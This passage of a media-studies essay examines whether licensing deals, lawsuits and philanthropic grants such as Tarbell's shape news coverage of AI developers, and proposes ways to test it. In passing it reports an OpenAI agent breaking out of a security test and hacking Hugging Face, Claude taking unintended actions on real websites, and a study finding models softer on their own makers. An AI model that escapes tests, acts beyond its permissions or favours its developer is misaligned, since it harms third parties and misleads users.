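OpenAI has signed about 20 licensing deals with publishers and faces a similar number of lawsuits, according to *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR* (Tobitt, 2026). Some publishers both license their work to AI developers and sue them. The New York Times, for example, is suing OpenAI and Perplexity while licensing its articles to Amazon.

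This makes the Times a good test of whether money influences coverage. If it does, the paper should have become harsher towards OpenAI after suing it in December 2023 and softer towards Amazon after their deal in May 2025, relative to other newspapers. A general dislike of technology companies would produce only the first change. But the first change would be hard to interpret, because OpenAI's board had fired and rehired Sam Altman only a month before the lawsuit, which may have changed coverage of the company everywhere.

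Publishers are also trying to bargain together. The Guardian, the Financial Times, the Telegraph, the BBC and Sky News launched the Standards for Publisher Usage Rights coalition (SPUR) in February 2026 to agree on common licensing standards. More than 40 members joined in October, including the Times, The Atlantic and The Economist. Press Gazette, the trade publication that keeps the list of AI deals, joined as an associate member, so it now belongs to a group seeking better deals for publishers.

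SPUR doesn't sell licences, and its members can still make their own deals. But the RSL Collective plans to offer AI companies one licence covering all its members' work for a single price. It had about 1,500 media members when the Reuters Institute spoke to its co-founder, but the licence wasn't yet active.

Membership in these groups doesn't show which way an outlet's finances push its coverage. The Financial Times and The Atlantic belong to SPUR and have contracts with OpenAI. They would benefit if AI companies had to pay more for news, but they could also lose the money they already receive.

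The joint negotiating body for almost the entire Danish news industry announced a lawsuit against OpenAI in February 2026, alleging that the company trained its models on Danish journalism until at least the summer of 2024. Danish readers who suspect one newspaper of being unfair to OpenAI will therefore struggle to find another without the same interest.

### Readers lost to AI answers

Publishers earn money from advertising and subscriptions when people visit their sites, and lose some of it when people get their answers from an AI summary instead. In May 2024, Google launched AI Overviews, summaries that appear above ordinary search results. The Reuters Institute cites American data from the analytics company Similarweb showing that, over the following year, more searches ended without a click and fewer people reached news sites from search. In the institute's own survey, only a third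 of users said they consistently clicked on the sources under AI answers, and 28% said they rarely or never did.

Losing traffic to Google gives publishers a reason to resent it, but the loss isn't a financial tie because it involves no contract or legal claim. Nearly every publisher has this reason, including those with licensing deals, so researchers couldn't measure its effect by comparing tied with untied outlets. They could instead check whether coverage of Google became harsher at sites that relied heavily on search than at sites whose readers mostly come directly.

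Coverage of AI developers might have become softer. Like the newspapers that lost classified advertising to Craigslist, a publisher that loses search traffic may become more careful in how it covers the companies that still pay it, including any AI company that offers to replace the lost income.

Ponsford (2026) reported in *The prisoner's dilemma* that British publishers complain about Google at industry events and mostly agree that they must negotiate together, but many are privately signing deals with it. The deals give Google access to the publishers' articles for AI training and AI search in return for cash and a little traffic. A publisher that refuses gets neither while its competitors get both, so each seems to have a reason to sign even if all would do better by holding out. A newspaper that attacks Google in public may therefore be taking its money, and because the deals are confidential,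 a researcher might wrongly classify the newspaper as having no financial ties to Google.

### The Tarbell Center and NBC News

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a non-profit founded in 2022, pays journalists to cover AI at other organisations' newsrooms. Fellows train for three months and then work at a newsroom for nine months, which can be extended by a year. The Center's *Fellowship* page lists salaries of $75,000 to $120,000, or up to $135,000 for senior fellows. Past hosts include Time, CBS News and MIT Technology Review.

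Many of Tarbell's donors worry about the dangers of AI. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a database of grants, puts Tarbell's total funding since 2022 at about $26 million. Coefficient Giving, which manages the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, gave 89% of that. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, gave $150,000, or 0.6%.

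In autumn 2025, NBC News published a story by a Tarbell fellow about OpenAI's legal threats against non-profits that had criticised it. The Future of Life Institute was one of the groups in the story. OpenAI complained privately to NBC that Tarbell had paid the author and received some of its funding from the institute, according to *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025). NBC then quietly added a disclosure to the story.

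According to Tani, OpenAI objected to who had paid for the reporting, not to the reporting itself. The company declined to comment to him, so its complaint is known only from his account. It did defend its conduct towards the non-profits. Krietzberg (2025), in *OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield*, reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, played down the subpoenas (legal demands for information) as routine fact-finding during the company's legal battle with Elon Musk.

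Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's executive director, said that a strict firewall separates its funding from fellows' work and that Tarbell "never directs coverage, assignments, or angles". He accused OpenAI of trying to discredit the reporting instead of answering it. Coefficient Giving said it was not involved in coverage decisions. People familiar with the arrangements at NBC, Bloomberg and Vox Media told Tani that the newsrooms' own editors supervise the fellows.

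Tani, Semafor's media editor, thinks Tarbell fellows have produced newsworthy scoops, some positive about AI and some critical of both OpenAI and Anthropic. But he suggests that, with trust in the media at a record low, editors may want to think twice about taking journalists paid by an organisation with an ideological view of AI. Semafor had taken sponsorship from Microsoft, and it briefly had a Tarbell fellow but published none of the fellow's work.

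OpenAI was right that readers should have known about the institute's money, but it is much less likely that the money changed the story. A donor that gave 0.6% of Tarbell's funds has little power over it, and NBC's editors still had to approve the article. The subject was also newsworthy without Tarbell. Krietzberg had written about the subpoenas in October, after the general counsel of Encode, another non-profit, described receiving two.

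Coefficient Giving has far more potential influence, since Tarbell would lose most of its income without it. Crosson's firewall is meant to stop donors from using that influence on particular stories, but Tarbell can affect coverage before fellows reach a newsroom, because it interviews candidates before the newsrooms do and designs the fellows' training. Tarbell says it selects fellows for "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment". Even so, people who already worry about AI may be more likely to apply, and three months of lessons may affect which subjects they consider important.

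### Grants and investments

Tarbell is now giving money to newsrooms directly. In October 2026 it pledged to spend $10 million by the end of 2027, as Tani (2026) reported in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*. Its earlier grants totalled about $400,000 over four years. The first two grants in the new programme are $480,000 for Machine Gods, a podcast made with the public broadcaster NPR, and $250,000 for an NPR reporting team that covers power and influence.

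Grant recipients make all editorial decisions, but Tarbell has published a list of subjects it wants to fund. According to *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* (Roush, 2026), these include scrutiny of the leading AI companies, lobbying, AI incidents and AI's potential benefits. As with other foundations' grants, the money is more likely to affect which subjects reporters cover than what they conclude. OpenAI has given American newsrooms about as much in cash as Tarbell has raised in total, but much of OpenAI's money pays for local news and experiments with AI tools. Tarbell's money pays for reporting on AI, so a dollar from Tarbell probably changes AI coverage more than a dollar from OpenAI.

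Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*, describes a second firewall, between Tarbell and the newsrooms it funds. Tarbell also names donors who give more than $10,000 and asks newsrooms to disclose its support.

Some of this philanthropic money comes from people who have invested in AI. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, according to 凤凰网's *纽约时报AI专栏作者被曝接受Anthropic投资方资助，刊文未披露资金关系引独立性争议* (2026), a Chinese news report based on an article by the American site ZeroHedge. The report also covers a dispute over a New York Times opinion writer who had received money from Tarbell and from Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation that owns Anthropic shares. Crosson replied that Tarbell had funded a different article, about data centres, which disclosed the grant. Omidyar Network said the reporters it supports have full editorial independence.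 凤凰网 found no direct evidence of interference.

A funder who fears AI might encourage tougher reporting on every developer, while one who owns Anthropic shares would gain if only OpenAI got tougher coverage. The scoops critical of both companies are some evidence against a bias in Anthropic's favor, but a handful of stories can't rule it out.

Other newsrooms that cover AI have similar funders. Proof News, an investigative outlet, lists an Omidyar Network programme among its donors and says it keeps a firewall between its revenue and its coverage. Transformer, a newsletter that Tarbell publishes, gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving. Its *Editorial standards and ethics* bars staff from owning shares in companies they cover and commits the newsletter to disclosing when it reports on or interviews a funder. That commitment doesn't clearly cover stories about companies a funder has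 invested in.

Transformer says there is a chance that AI could soon transform society and pose large-scale risks, and that it covers AI "through that lens". Disclosing this view makes it easier for readers to allow for it, but doesn't show whether the funding affects individual stories.

Funders who distrust AI developers don't all want the same coverage. The Pulitzer Center, an American non-profit that supports journalism, gives reporters up to $25,000 each to investigate AI. Its article *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* accuses technology companies of capturing the media through grants and of promoting "extinction narratives". The center wants more reporting on the harm AI is doing now. If its money influenced coverage, reporters might write more about surveillance and data centres and less about the catastrophic risks that concern many of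 Tarbell's donors.

### Has the money changed coverage?

No published study appears to measure how lawsuits, lost traffic or philanthropic money affect what outlets write about AI developers. Research on other disputes suggests that such financial interests could affect coverage. American newspapers' editorials on free airwaves in 1996 matched their owners' interests, and Canadian newspapers ran opinion pieces demanding more money from Google when their publishers stood to receive it. Both findings concern opinion pieces about the financial benefit at stake, so they are weak evidence about news reports on AI safety.

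The closest thing to a test of Tarbell's influence is *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, in which the Washington Examiner, a conservative magazine, reviewed articles by Tarbell's 2025 fellows. It found that AI safety and regulation were among the fellows' most frequent subjects, and that many of their stories took angles popular with effective altruists, members of a philanthropic movement that takes AI risk seriously. It also found a handful of stories about AI's benefits.

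The review didn't compare the fellows with other AI reporters. Its list of worrying subjects includes deepfakes, cheating and data centres' energy use, which many reporters cover without Tarbell's support. The Washington Examiner itself notes that negative headlines attract more readers, so any newsroom has a commercial reason to run alarming stories about AI.

The review does suggest that Tarbell's money probably increases the amount of AI coverage, even if every article is fair. Tarbell had seven fellows in 2024 and 16 in 2025, and NBC took one on a month before it announced major layoffs. A newsroom that is cutting staff might not otherwise have paid for another AI reporter.

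Comparing fellows with staff reporters at the same newsroom would show whether fellows choose different subjects or treat the same events more harshly. It wouldn't show whether Tarbell caused any difference, because a reporter who applies to spend a year on AI may already have strong views about it. Comparing newsrooms that received a fellow with newsrooms that asked for one but didn't get one would help separate the effect of the fellowship from a newsroom's existing interest in AI.

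## What does existing coverage of AI show?

No published study appears to have compared how outlets with and without financial ties to an AI developer report on it, or how one outlet reported on a developer before and after signing a deal with it. Researchers in journalism, economics and computational social science have measured the tone of AI news, its subjects and the companies it mentions, but they haven't sorted the outlets by who pays them. The closest studies are about ownership, specifically how The Washington Post covered Amazon around the time that Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, bought the newspaper in 2013.

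### The Post's coverage of Amazon

*The Bezos-Gate* (Weitz, Johren and colleagues, 2019) compared The Washington Post's online articles before and after Jeff Bezos bought the newspaper, using The New York Times and The Guardian as a baseline. All three newspapers wrote more about Amazon after the sale. The Post's language became more emotional and less positive, the opposite of what we would expect if it were protecting its owner's company. Weitz, Johren and colleagues call their work a first step and warn that distortions in the data limit the results. Sentiment scores are also a crude measure of slant, since an article about Amazon's struggling competitors can use negative language and still favor Amazon.

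*Does the Billionaire Model Work?*, a data project from Hong Kong Baptist University, found similar emotional language in 203 Post stories and 281 Times stories about Amazon from 2012 to 2015. But the Times's stories averaged about 1,500 words and the Post's about 1,000, and the Times used words such as "tax" and "revenue" more often. Bezos's ownership might have made the Post less interested in Amazon's finances, or the Post may just have preferred shorter articles. The project combines the four years, so it can't show whether the differences began when Bezos bought the paper.

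A 2017 count by the media-watch group FAIR found that of 190 stories about Amazon in the Post, the Times and The Wall Street Journal over a year, only 6% leaned negative and none was an investigative exposé (Common Dreams, *If You're Looking for Evidence of WaPo Media Bias Against Bernie Sanders*, 2019). Bezos owned only the Post, so the low combined figure may reflect ordinary business reporting more than his influence. Geoffrey Fowler, a former Post technology columnist, wrote that nobody there ever told him he couldn't write about Amazon (Roush, *The truth about covering Amazon for Washington Post*, 2026). The Post has since cut its technology coverage, which could reduce scrutiny of Amazon whatever the reason for the cuts.

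We can infer little about licensing from this, because an owner has far more power over a newspaper than a customer does. Damon Beres of The Atlantic publicly called his employer's deal with OpenAI a "devil's bargain", and Bryan Walsh of Vox was similarly scathing about Vox's, according to GZERO Media's *Publishers are cashing in on AI*. Their editors evidently allowed criticism of the deals, but such criticism does OpenAI less harm than an investigation of its safety record would.

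Research on whether licensing changes what chatbots show does not measure how a publisher's reporters write about AI developers. OtterlyAI and PressRanger's *AI Licensing Deals Study* (2026) found that ChatGPT cited pages from publishers with OpenAI deals 48% more often than pages from publishers without them. Felix Simon, a researcher at the Reuters Institute, told Poynter (2024) that links to partners had probably been part of the deals. Those links could bring a publisher readers and so make its contract more valuable.

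A researcher who wanted to run the missing test of whether financial ties bias coverage could use the Tow Center's tracker to identify publicly known ties. According to CJR, the tracker covers deals, lawsuits and grants between publishers and AI companies.

### A cautious press, or a gloomy one?

*The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) found that North American newspapers tell more cautionary stories about AI than English-language outlets in China, India and the Middle East. Piper and Pearman collected articles from 12 outlets between January 2022 and September 2024. Of these, 8,924 were about AI, and another 4,000 came up in the same search but were not mainly about it.

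Two language models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, then generated a one-sentence moral for each story and reduced it to a few keywords. A story counted as cautionary if its keywords included any of 13 terms, such as "risk", "privacy" or "accountability". In a check of 100 articles, human readers judged 96% of GPT-4o's keywords and 82% of Gemini's at least moderately relevant.

North American articles about AI were 15.1 percentage points more likely to have a cautionary moral. This gap could reflect a particular worry about AI or a habit of reporting everything negatively. The models rated 33.1% of North American AI articles as negative, compared with 12.8% to 14.7% in the other regions. But they rated 40.8% of the North American comparison articles as negative, compared with 14.9% to 24.5% elsewhere. Once Piper and Pearman accounted for sentiment, the gap in cautionary morals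 shrank to 5.0 points. They conclude that much of North America's caution about AI is part of a broader negative style.

That conclusion may go too far, because the question printed in the paper's appendix asks the models how a story represents AI, not how negative the story is overall. A story that makes AI look bad will usually have a cautionary moral, so adjusting for sentiment removes some real concern about AI along with any general negativity. The rating is also hard to interpret for a comparison article that barely mentions AI.

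The remaining 5 points come from the comparison with Chinese and Indian outlets. After the adjustment, North American and Middle Eastern outlets hardly differ.

North American coverage of AI was most negative when it concerned politics, law, and media and entertainment, and more positive when it concerned healthcare, computer chips and finance. Publishers' disputes with AI companies may have made the coverage of media and entertainment more negative, but so may the actors' and writers' strikes, which were partly over AI. Even in North America, about two-thirds of the AI articles were neutral or positive. This helps reconcile the study with the complaint from speakers in the Reuters Institute's *AI and the Future of News 2025* (2025) that coverage focused too much on hype.

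Piper and Pearman's sample includes several outlets with ties to AI developers, but they didn't examine those outlets separately. The Wall Street Journal supplied 39% of the North American articles about AI. Its owner signed a deal with OpenAI less than four months before the sample ends. The New York Times, which supplied another quarter, was suing OpenAI by then. The South China Morning Post supplied more than half of the Chinese articles and belongs to Alibaba, which develops its own AI models.

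The main result doesn't depend on any single newspaper, since the adjusted gap stayed between 3.9 and 6.3 points when Piper and Pearman left out each one in turn. That doesn't show how any newspaper treats a particular company. The Chinese outlets had low negativity, but this doesn't show that Alibaba's ownership affects the Morning Post, because the study combines that newspaper with the state-controlled China Daily. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, cites an analysis of Chinese state-aligned media that found almost no discussion of AI's risks.

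Paluch's (2026) master's thesis at the University of Vienna, *Emotional Tone and Foresight in Media Discourse on Artificial Intelligence (2018–2024)*, followed American coverage for longer. It used word-counting software on 14,752 articles from 14 outlets. Paluch expected the tone to become more positive, but it fell by 0.031 standard deviations a year, while language about the future shifted towards hopeful words by 0.026 standard deviations a year. Over the seven years, each change adds up to about a fifth of a standard deviation, which few readers would notice.

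Hopeful language increased fastest at politically centrist outlets. OpenAI's early partners were also mostly establishment publishers from the centre-left to the centre-right, while partisan ones such as Breitbart got no deals, according to Semafor's *AI companies freeze out partisan media*. This overlap doesn't establish that OpenAI's money made the centrist press more optimistic. OpenAI's first known licence with a news publisher dates from July 2023, five and a half years into Paluch's data, and the thesis fits a straight line to all seven years, so it can't show whether the optimism grew before or after the payments began.

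### Extinction, malfunctions and AI incidents

Politics also affects which dangers outlets write about. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used GPT-4o to classify the harms mentioned in 12,385 articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Of the American articles that mentioned a harm, 37.3% covered economic, social or environmental damage, 31.1% covered deliberate misuse, and 20.0% covered safety failures and limitations.

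The 20% figure includes ordinary malfunctions as well as AI escaping human control, so it doesn't measure how often newspapers discuss catastrophe. Left-leaning outlets tended to write about weaknesses such as ChatGPT's easily broken safeguards, while right-leaning outlets concentrated on systems capable of mass harm or human extinction. A study comparing OpenAI's mostly centrist partners with other outlets could therefore find a difference in coverage of catastrophic risk that was unrelated to money.

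Allaham and colleagues also missed many of the articles most relevant to this question. They found links to 178,172 suitable articles but could download only 31,252, because the rest were no longer online or were behind a paywall or sign-up page. Several publishers with large AI deals, including News Corp and The New York Times, charge readers for much of their journalism.

The main public databases of AI incidents have a more serious gap. They rely on news reports, unlike the official list of car recalls, so they probably lack any incident that no outlet reported.

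*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes how incidents go missing from the record. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause, and leave a record that survives. If an incident has an 80% chance of passing each stage, it has about a 51% chance of passing all three, but at 40% per stage the chance falls to about 6%. An American chatbot that says something shocking and goes viral is more likely to be recorded than a credit-scoring system that quietly penalises certain neighbourhoods in a country where few people speak English. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examined 1,331 incidents involving children, makes a similar point about harms that build up slowly, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

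*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) analysed 1,901 incidents recorded in databases and found more linked to OpenAI than to any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet, Google's owner. Reporters evidently publish plenty of bad news about OpenAI. The count doesn't show which outlets published it, or whether OpenAI had more incidents than other companies or just attracted more attention.

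Researchers also can't rely on counting how many reports each newspaper has in a database. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) warns that the number of reports attached to an incident in the AI Incident Database, one of the largest, doesn't measure how much media attention it received, because people submit only a small fraction of the relevant articles. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) assembled 9,705 incident articles from three databases, but kept only one article per incident from each. That suits its purpose of classifying how organisations respond to failures, but its data can't be used to compare how newspapers with and without financial ties to AI developers reported the same incident.

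### Favourable coverage without payments

Developers can get favourable coverage from outlets they have never paid. *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News* (Hernandes and Corsi, 2024) examined 3,560 articles that 13 popular Brazilian outlets published between July 2023 and February 2024. Fifteen of the 20 most frequent names related to large technology companies, led by ChatGPT, OpenAI and Google. The articles mentioned racism only 52 times.

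Hernandes and Corsi used software to group articles by their vocabulary. It put 44% under the economy (mostly about AI at work), 26% under society (including elections and deepfakes) and 23% under products. They conclude that corporate agendas strongly influence the news and leave little room for social concerns. Their second grouping method weakens the conclusion about social concerns, because it put more articles under society (944) than under products (647) or the economy (556), though it left many unclassified.

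Counting names also can't show who supplied an article's information. A critical article about OpenAI firing Sam Altman will mention both repeatedly. Hernandes and Corsi also read the most typical articles on each topic to support their conclusion, and found that many repeated product announcements with little scrutiny.

Licensing deals can hardly explain this, since the earliest known deal with a news publisher dates from the month the Brazilian sample begins. Google had already been funding journalism for years, so its money could have had some influence. But ordinary working conditions in newsrooms could produce the same coverage. The table shows the pattern each explanation predicts.

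| Explanation | Which companies benefit | Where the coverage is softer | When it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | The company that pays | Outlets with a tie to it | When a deal starts, comes up for renewal or ends |
| Dependence on company sources | Companies that produce a lot of publicity | Stories that begin with an announcement | When reporters find other sources |
| Access to executives | Companies that grant interviews | Reporters who get or want interviews | When a reporter gains or loses access |
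| Launches and embargoes | Whichever company has a new product | Most outlets at once | For a few days around the launch |
| Few specialist reporters | AI companies in general | Outlets without specialists | When an outlet hires or loses one |

Reporters who are short of time often rely on material from public relations agencies, and some repeat its claims. That should matter most when a story begins with a press release. When an AI incident comes to light in a court filing, no press release has framed the story. If an outlet paid by an AI developer also covered these incidents more gently than its competitors did, the difference would be harder to explain without the payment.

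Product launches produce a brief burst of coverage. On the busiest day in the Brazilian data, 19 of the 53 articles were about Google launching its Bard chatbot in the country. Companies often brief reporters before a launch under an embargo, an agreement not to publish until a set time. This gives reporters time to prepare, but an outlet that has agreed not to discuss the product with outsiders can't ask an independent laboratory to test it. Launches and embargoes should affect outlets with and without financial ties to the developer alike if both got the briefing. A payment's effect, by contrast, should continue in weeks when the developer has nothing to announce.

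Expertise is scarce partly because AI became a major subject suddenly. Only about 1% of the Fox News AI articles in the dataset behind *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) came from the dataset's first six months, before ChatGPT's release. iMEdD Lab's *AI and the Future of News* reports that at a March 2026 conference, Niamh McIntyre of the Bureau of Investigative Journalism and Joanna Kao of the Pulitzer Center said jargon and "big tech narratives" could intimidate reporters who don't specialise in AI.

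A shortage of specialist reporters could hide the effect of payments. If a local newspaper with no financial ties to OpenAI is too trusting because its reporters lack experience, its coverage could look as favourable to the company as that of a large newspaper that is too gentle because OpenAI pays it.

Access is the hardest explanation to separate from payment, because both give an outlet a reason to please a particular company. A reporter who hopes to interview Altman may avoid annoying OpenAI whether or not OpenAI pays the publisher. Following reporters who change jobs could help separate the two. If a reporter still covers OpenAI gently after moving from an outlet that OpenAI pays to one it doesn't, access or personal opinion is a better explanation than the old employer's contract.

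A licensing deal may also make an AI developer's executives more willing to talk to the outlet's reporters. Suppose a deal softens the outlet's coverage by 6 percentage points, 4 of them because of this better access. A study that compared only reporters with equal access would find an effect of 2 points, which is correct for the payment's direct influence but understates the effect of signing the deal.

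### Why negative coverage doesn't rule out favours

North American newspapers' negative coverage of AI is weak evidence that developers' money has bought them little, because favourable treatment of one company would barely change the average. Suppose a newspaper publishes 1,000 articles about AI in a year, 100 of them about a company that pays it, and a third of the other 900 are negative. Of the 100 articles about the company, 30 are negative, but 40 would have been without the payment. The payment has removed a quarter of the negative articles about the company, yet the negative share of the newspaper's AI coverage has fallen only from 34% to 33%. By Piper and Pearman's measure, the newspaper would still be more than twice as negative about AI as the average outlet in any other region they studied.

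An article can also be negative about AI without hurting any developer. A story about students cheating with chatbots counts as negative, but it may not criticise the company that made them. A warning that AI could destroy humanity may even support a developer's claims about how powerful its models are. To detect favouritism, researchers would have to measure how articles treat a named company.

A study's choice of software for rating sentiment could affect its results. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) asked 21 AI models to discuss 206 negative news stories about the seven companies that made the models. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek tended to be more positive about their own makers' controversies than other models were. The paper tested open-ended discussion, not sentiment ratings. But if GPT-4o also rates criticism of OpenAI as milder than it is, a study that relies on those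 ratings will understate how negative the coverage is. The error would largely cancel out in a comparison of how two newspapers cover OpenAI, but not in a comparison of how one newspaper covers OpenAI and Anthropic.

Most of the money also came too late to affect the existing results. The Brazilian sample ends in February 2024. The other three end between September and December of that year, a few months after News Corp's deal with OpenAI but before Amazon's deal with The New York Times and Meta's with News Corp.

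## What should we expect in reporting on AI incidents and capabilities, and how could it be tested?

An AI developer's money should affect some stories more than others. OpenAI would like less attention for its failures and more for its new products, and it has much less reason to care what an outlet writes about Anthropic. Research on advertisers, owners and lenders suggests how coverage of each kind of story might change, although nobody has yet tested this on AI news.

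### What a developer wants from each story

Suppose an AI agent made by OpenAI deletes a customer's files. We should expect an outlet that OpenAI pays to be less likely than other outlets to report it, and more likely to keep the story short or drop it after a day. The difference should be small for an incident that every competitor is covering and larger for one that few reporters know about.

Many incidents also involve two companies, the provider that built the system and the deployer that put it to use. *Whose Risks Count?* applies this distinction to thousands of cases. If a clinic's chatbot runs on an OpenAI model and gives dangerous advice, an outlet with financial ties to OpenAI can report every fact and still help the company by naming only the clinic in the headline.

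An outlet that OpenAI pays will probably treat an incident at Anthropic much as an outlet with no such ties would. OpenAI might like to see harsh coverage of a competitor, but it is unlikely to cancel a contract because the coverage was mild. But some incidents make the whole industry look bad. If Anthropic's agents escape from a test, readers may doubt OpenAI's agents too, and an outlet tied to OpenAI would have a reason to describe the escape as Anthropic's mistake instead of a problem with agents in general.

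General coverage of AI risk is harder to predict, because developers publicise dangers themselves. *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (Cameron, 2026) describes a July 2026 blog post in which OpenAI announced that one of its agents had broken out of a security test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI and other developers were promoting their models for cybersecurity work at the time. Hugging Face had already revealed the attack, so OpenAI had good reason to publish its account apart from marketing. But a model that can break into another company's computers frightens some readers and impresses others, including potential customers.

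A developer benefits from articles that present its systems as powerful and the company as careful. Articles that call the company negligent hurt it, and may also make its technology sound less impressive. We should therefore expect payments to leave the amount of writing about AI risk roughly unchanged but reduce the share that blames the paying company or argues that it should pay for the damage. A researcher who only counted articles that warn about AI would miss this change, and might count an article that helps the company as criticism.

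The effect should be easiest to find in coverage of new models and products, because few readers will cancel a subscription over one more favourable article about a chatbot. There is clearer evidence that personal finance magazines promoted their advertisers' funds than that they protected them from criticism, and the same is true of European newspapers and the banks that lent to them. If financial ties have a similar effect on AI coverage, tied outlets should publish more articles about the paying company's launches than other outlets do, and include fewer results from independent tests. Minor products would make a better test than major ones, because technology reporters will write about a new flagship model regardless of financial ties.

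What we should expect in coverage of regulation depends on the law. Publishers want copyright law to make AI companies pay for articles, so a developer can't expect much support on copyright from the outlets it pays. Publishers have no comparable interest in safety testing or in who is liable when an agent causes damage, so a developer's payments could more easily influence coverage of those subjects. Any difference will probably appear on opinion pages first, as it did with the free airwaves in 1996.

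Developers often want the same thing from lawmakers. If OpenAI and Meta both opposed a bill, outlets that either company pays would have the same reason to criticise it, so comparing the two groups would not show whether the payments affected coverage. Researchers would need to compare them with outlets that receive no money from any AI developer, and to record each developer's position on the bill.

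### How far the comparison with car recalls goes

A car recall resembles an AI incident in one important way: readers want to know about the failure, while the company would prefer that they didn't. Beattie and colleagues worked out how much a manufacturer would have to pay for a newspaper's silence. In their model, with one symbol changed, the minimum is

**a = (ρ − m) × ξ × q × v**

Here ρ is the price of a subscription and m is the cost of supplying it. ξ measures how many people are close to subscribing or cancelling, q is the probability of a recall, and v is what news of a recall is worth to a reader. The right-hand side is the profit the newspaper loses by not covering recalls. If the news is worth half as much to readers, the manufacturer needs to pay the newspaper only half as much not to cover recalls.

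News of an AI incident is probably worth less to most readers than news of a recall. The owner of a car with faulty brakes can check the model and get a free repair. Someone who reads that an AI agent escaped from a test can do little about it, and a job applicant rejected by a faulty program may never find out. So R in the trade-off formula, the reader revenue a newsroom loses by softening a story, should be lower for most AI incidents than for recalls.

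This also makes research harder. Beattie and colleagues used each manufacturer's share of local cars to estimate how much a newspaper's readers wanted to know about its recalls. Local use of ChatGPT would be a poor measure of readers' interest in AI incidents, because AI systems often harm people who don't use them.

AI incidents also have no equivalent of a car recall notice. An American carmaker that discovers a faulty part must report it to the federal road safety agency, which publishes the details. The European Union and California require some AI developers to report serious incidents to the authorities, and New York will from 2027, but none of these laws requires anyone to publish the reports, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*. An outlet that keeps quiet about an AI incident therefore runs less risk of a government agency revealing it.

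The comparison with car advertising is weakest for the largest AI incidents. Advertising reduced coverage of serious car faults more than minor ones, but an outlet with financial ties to a developer can hardly ignore an incident that leads every other news site. Omission seems most likely for medium-sized incidents, which are serious enough to worry the developer but obscure enough for competitors to miss.

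### What two newsrooms stand to lose

An outlet gains by softening a story when p × V is greater than R + C. The table applies this to a large publisher with a licensing deal and a small newsroom that depends on a developer's grant. **Every number in it is an assumption.**

| | Large publisher | Small newsroom |
|---|---|---|
| Money at stake (V) | $100m in remaining licence fees | $150,000 grant |
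| Increase in the chance of losing it (p) | 0.1 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Expected loss from publishing in full (p × V) | $100,000 | $7,500 |
| R + C of ignoring a story that competitors are running | $2.2m | $21,000 |
| R + C of moving that story down the page | $60,000 | $1,200 |
| R + C of dropping an exclusive | $200,000 | $2,500 |

The small newsroom has a higher p because a donor can decline to renew a grant more easily than a developer can break a contract. Dropping an exclusive does damage only if someone finds out, so the table uses a 2% chance that a scandal costs the publisher $10 million and a 5% chance that the small newsroom loses $50,000 in donations.

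With these numbers, when competitors are running a story, both outlets gain by moving it down the page but not by ignoring it. Only the small newsroom gains by dropping an exclusive. So money should mainly affect the placement and tone of stories at large publishers, while small grant-funded newsrooms may be more likely to leave stories out. A small newsroom rarely gets a scoop from inside OpenAI, so the stories it drops would more likely be about a local data centre or a school's chatbot.

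The result for exclusives is fragile because the publisher would also gain by dropping its exclusive if p rose above 0.2 points, which could easily happen during renewal negotiations. An exclusive may raise p, because the developer can blame one outlet for the whole story. The small newsroom would publish if p were below about 1.7 points.

Money is also an imperfect measure of what a small newsroom has to lose. If the grant pays for the newsroom's only technology reporter, the editor may fear losing the grant much more than you would expect from its $150,000 value. But people who work at a non-profit for modest pay may care a great deal about their independence, which would make C larger than the table assumes.

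### Choosing incidents and outlets

A test should start with incidents that became public on a known date, so that researchers can check which outlets covered them and how soon. The attack on Hugging Face has two useful dates. Hugging Face reported it in mid-July 2026, and OpenAI said on 21 July that its own unreleased models had carried it out, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026).

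Before OpenAI came forward on 21 July, outlets could write about the attack without knowing that OpenAI was responsible, so its payments could hardly have influenced them. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'This one was different from anything we had handled before'*, covered it on 20 July for TechRadar, whose owner, Future, has a licensing deal with OpenAI. Researchers could compare how much attention tied and untied outlets gave the story before and after 21 July. Every outlet had more reason to cover it after OpenAI came forward, but if attention grew less at tied outlets than at untied ones, differences in expertise or in general attitudes to AI would not easily explain the gap.

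OpenAI's incident can be compared with one at Anthropic, which reported on 9 October 2026 that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. No news publisher was known to have a paid deal with Anthropic at the time. If outlets that OpenAI pays covered its incident less thoroughly, relative to Anthropic's, than outlets without such ties did, that would be evidence of favouritism. The two incidents differ in seriousness and in how they came to light, but those differences are the same for every outlet.

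Two incidents are far too few, because one busy news day or one unavailable reporter could decide the result. Researchers would need dozens, including many smaller ones. They could find these in developers' reports, court filings and announcements by companies that were attacked.

Next, the researchers would have to sort outlets by their financial ties on the date of each incident. Tobitt (2026) tracks both deals and lawsuits in *Who's suing AI and who's signing*, and Digiday lists the 2025 deals in date order. The table shows how some outlets could be used in the test.

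| Outlet | Financial tie | Date | Use in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios | OpenAI pays it | Deal signed 15 January 2025 | Tied to OpenAI during the July 2026 incident |
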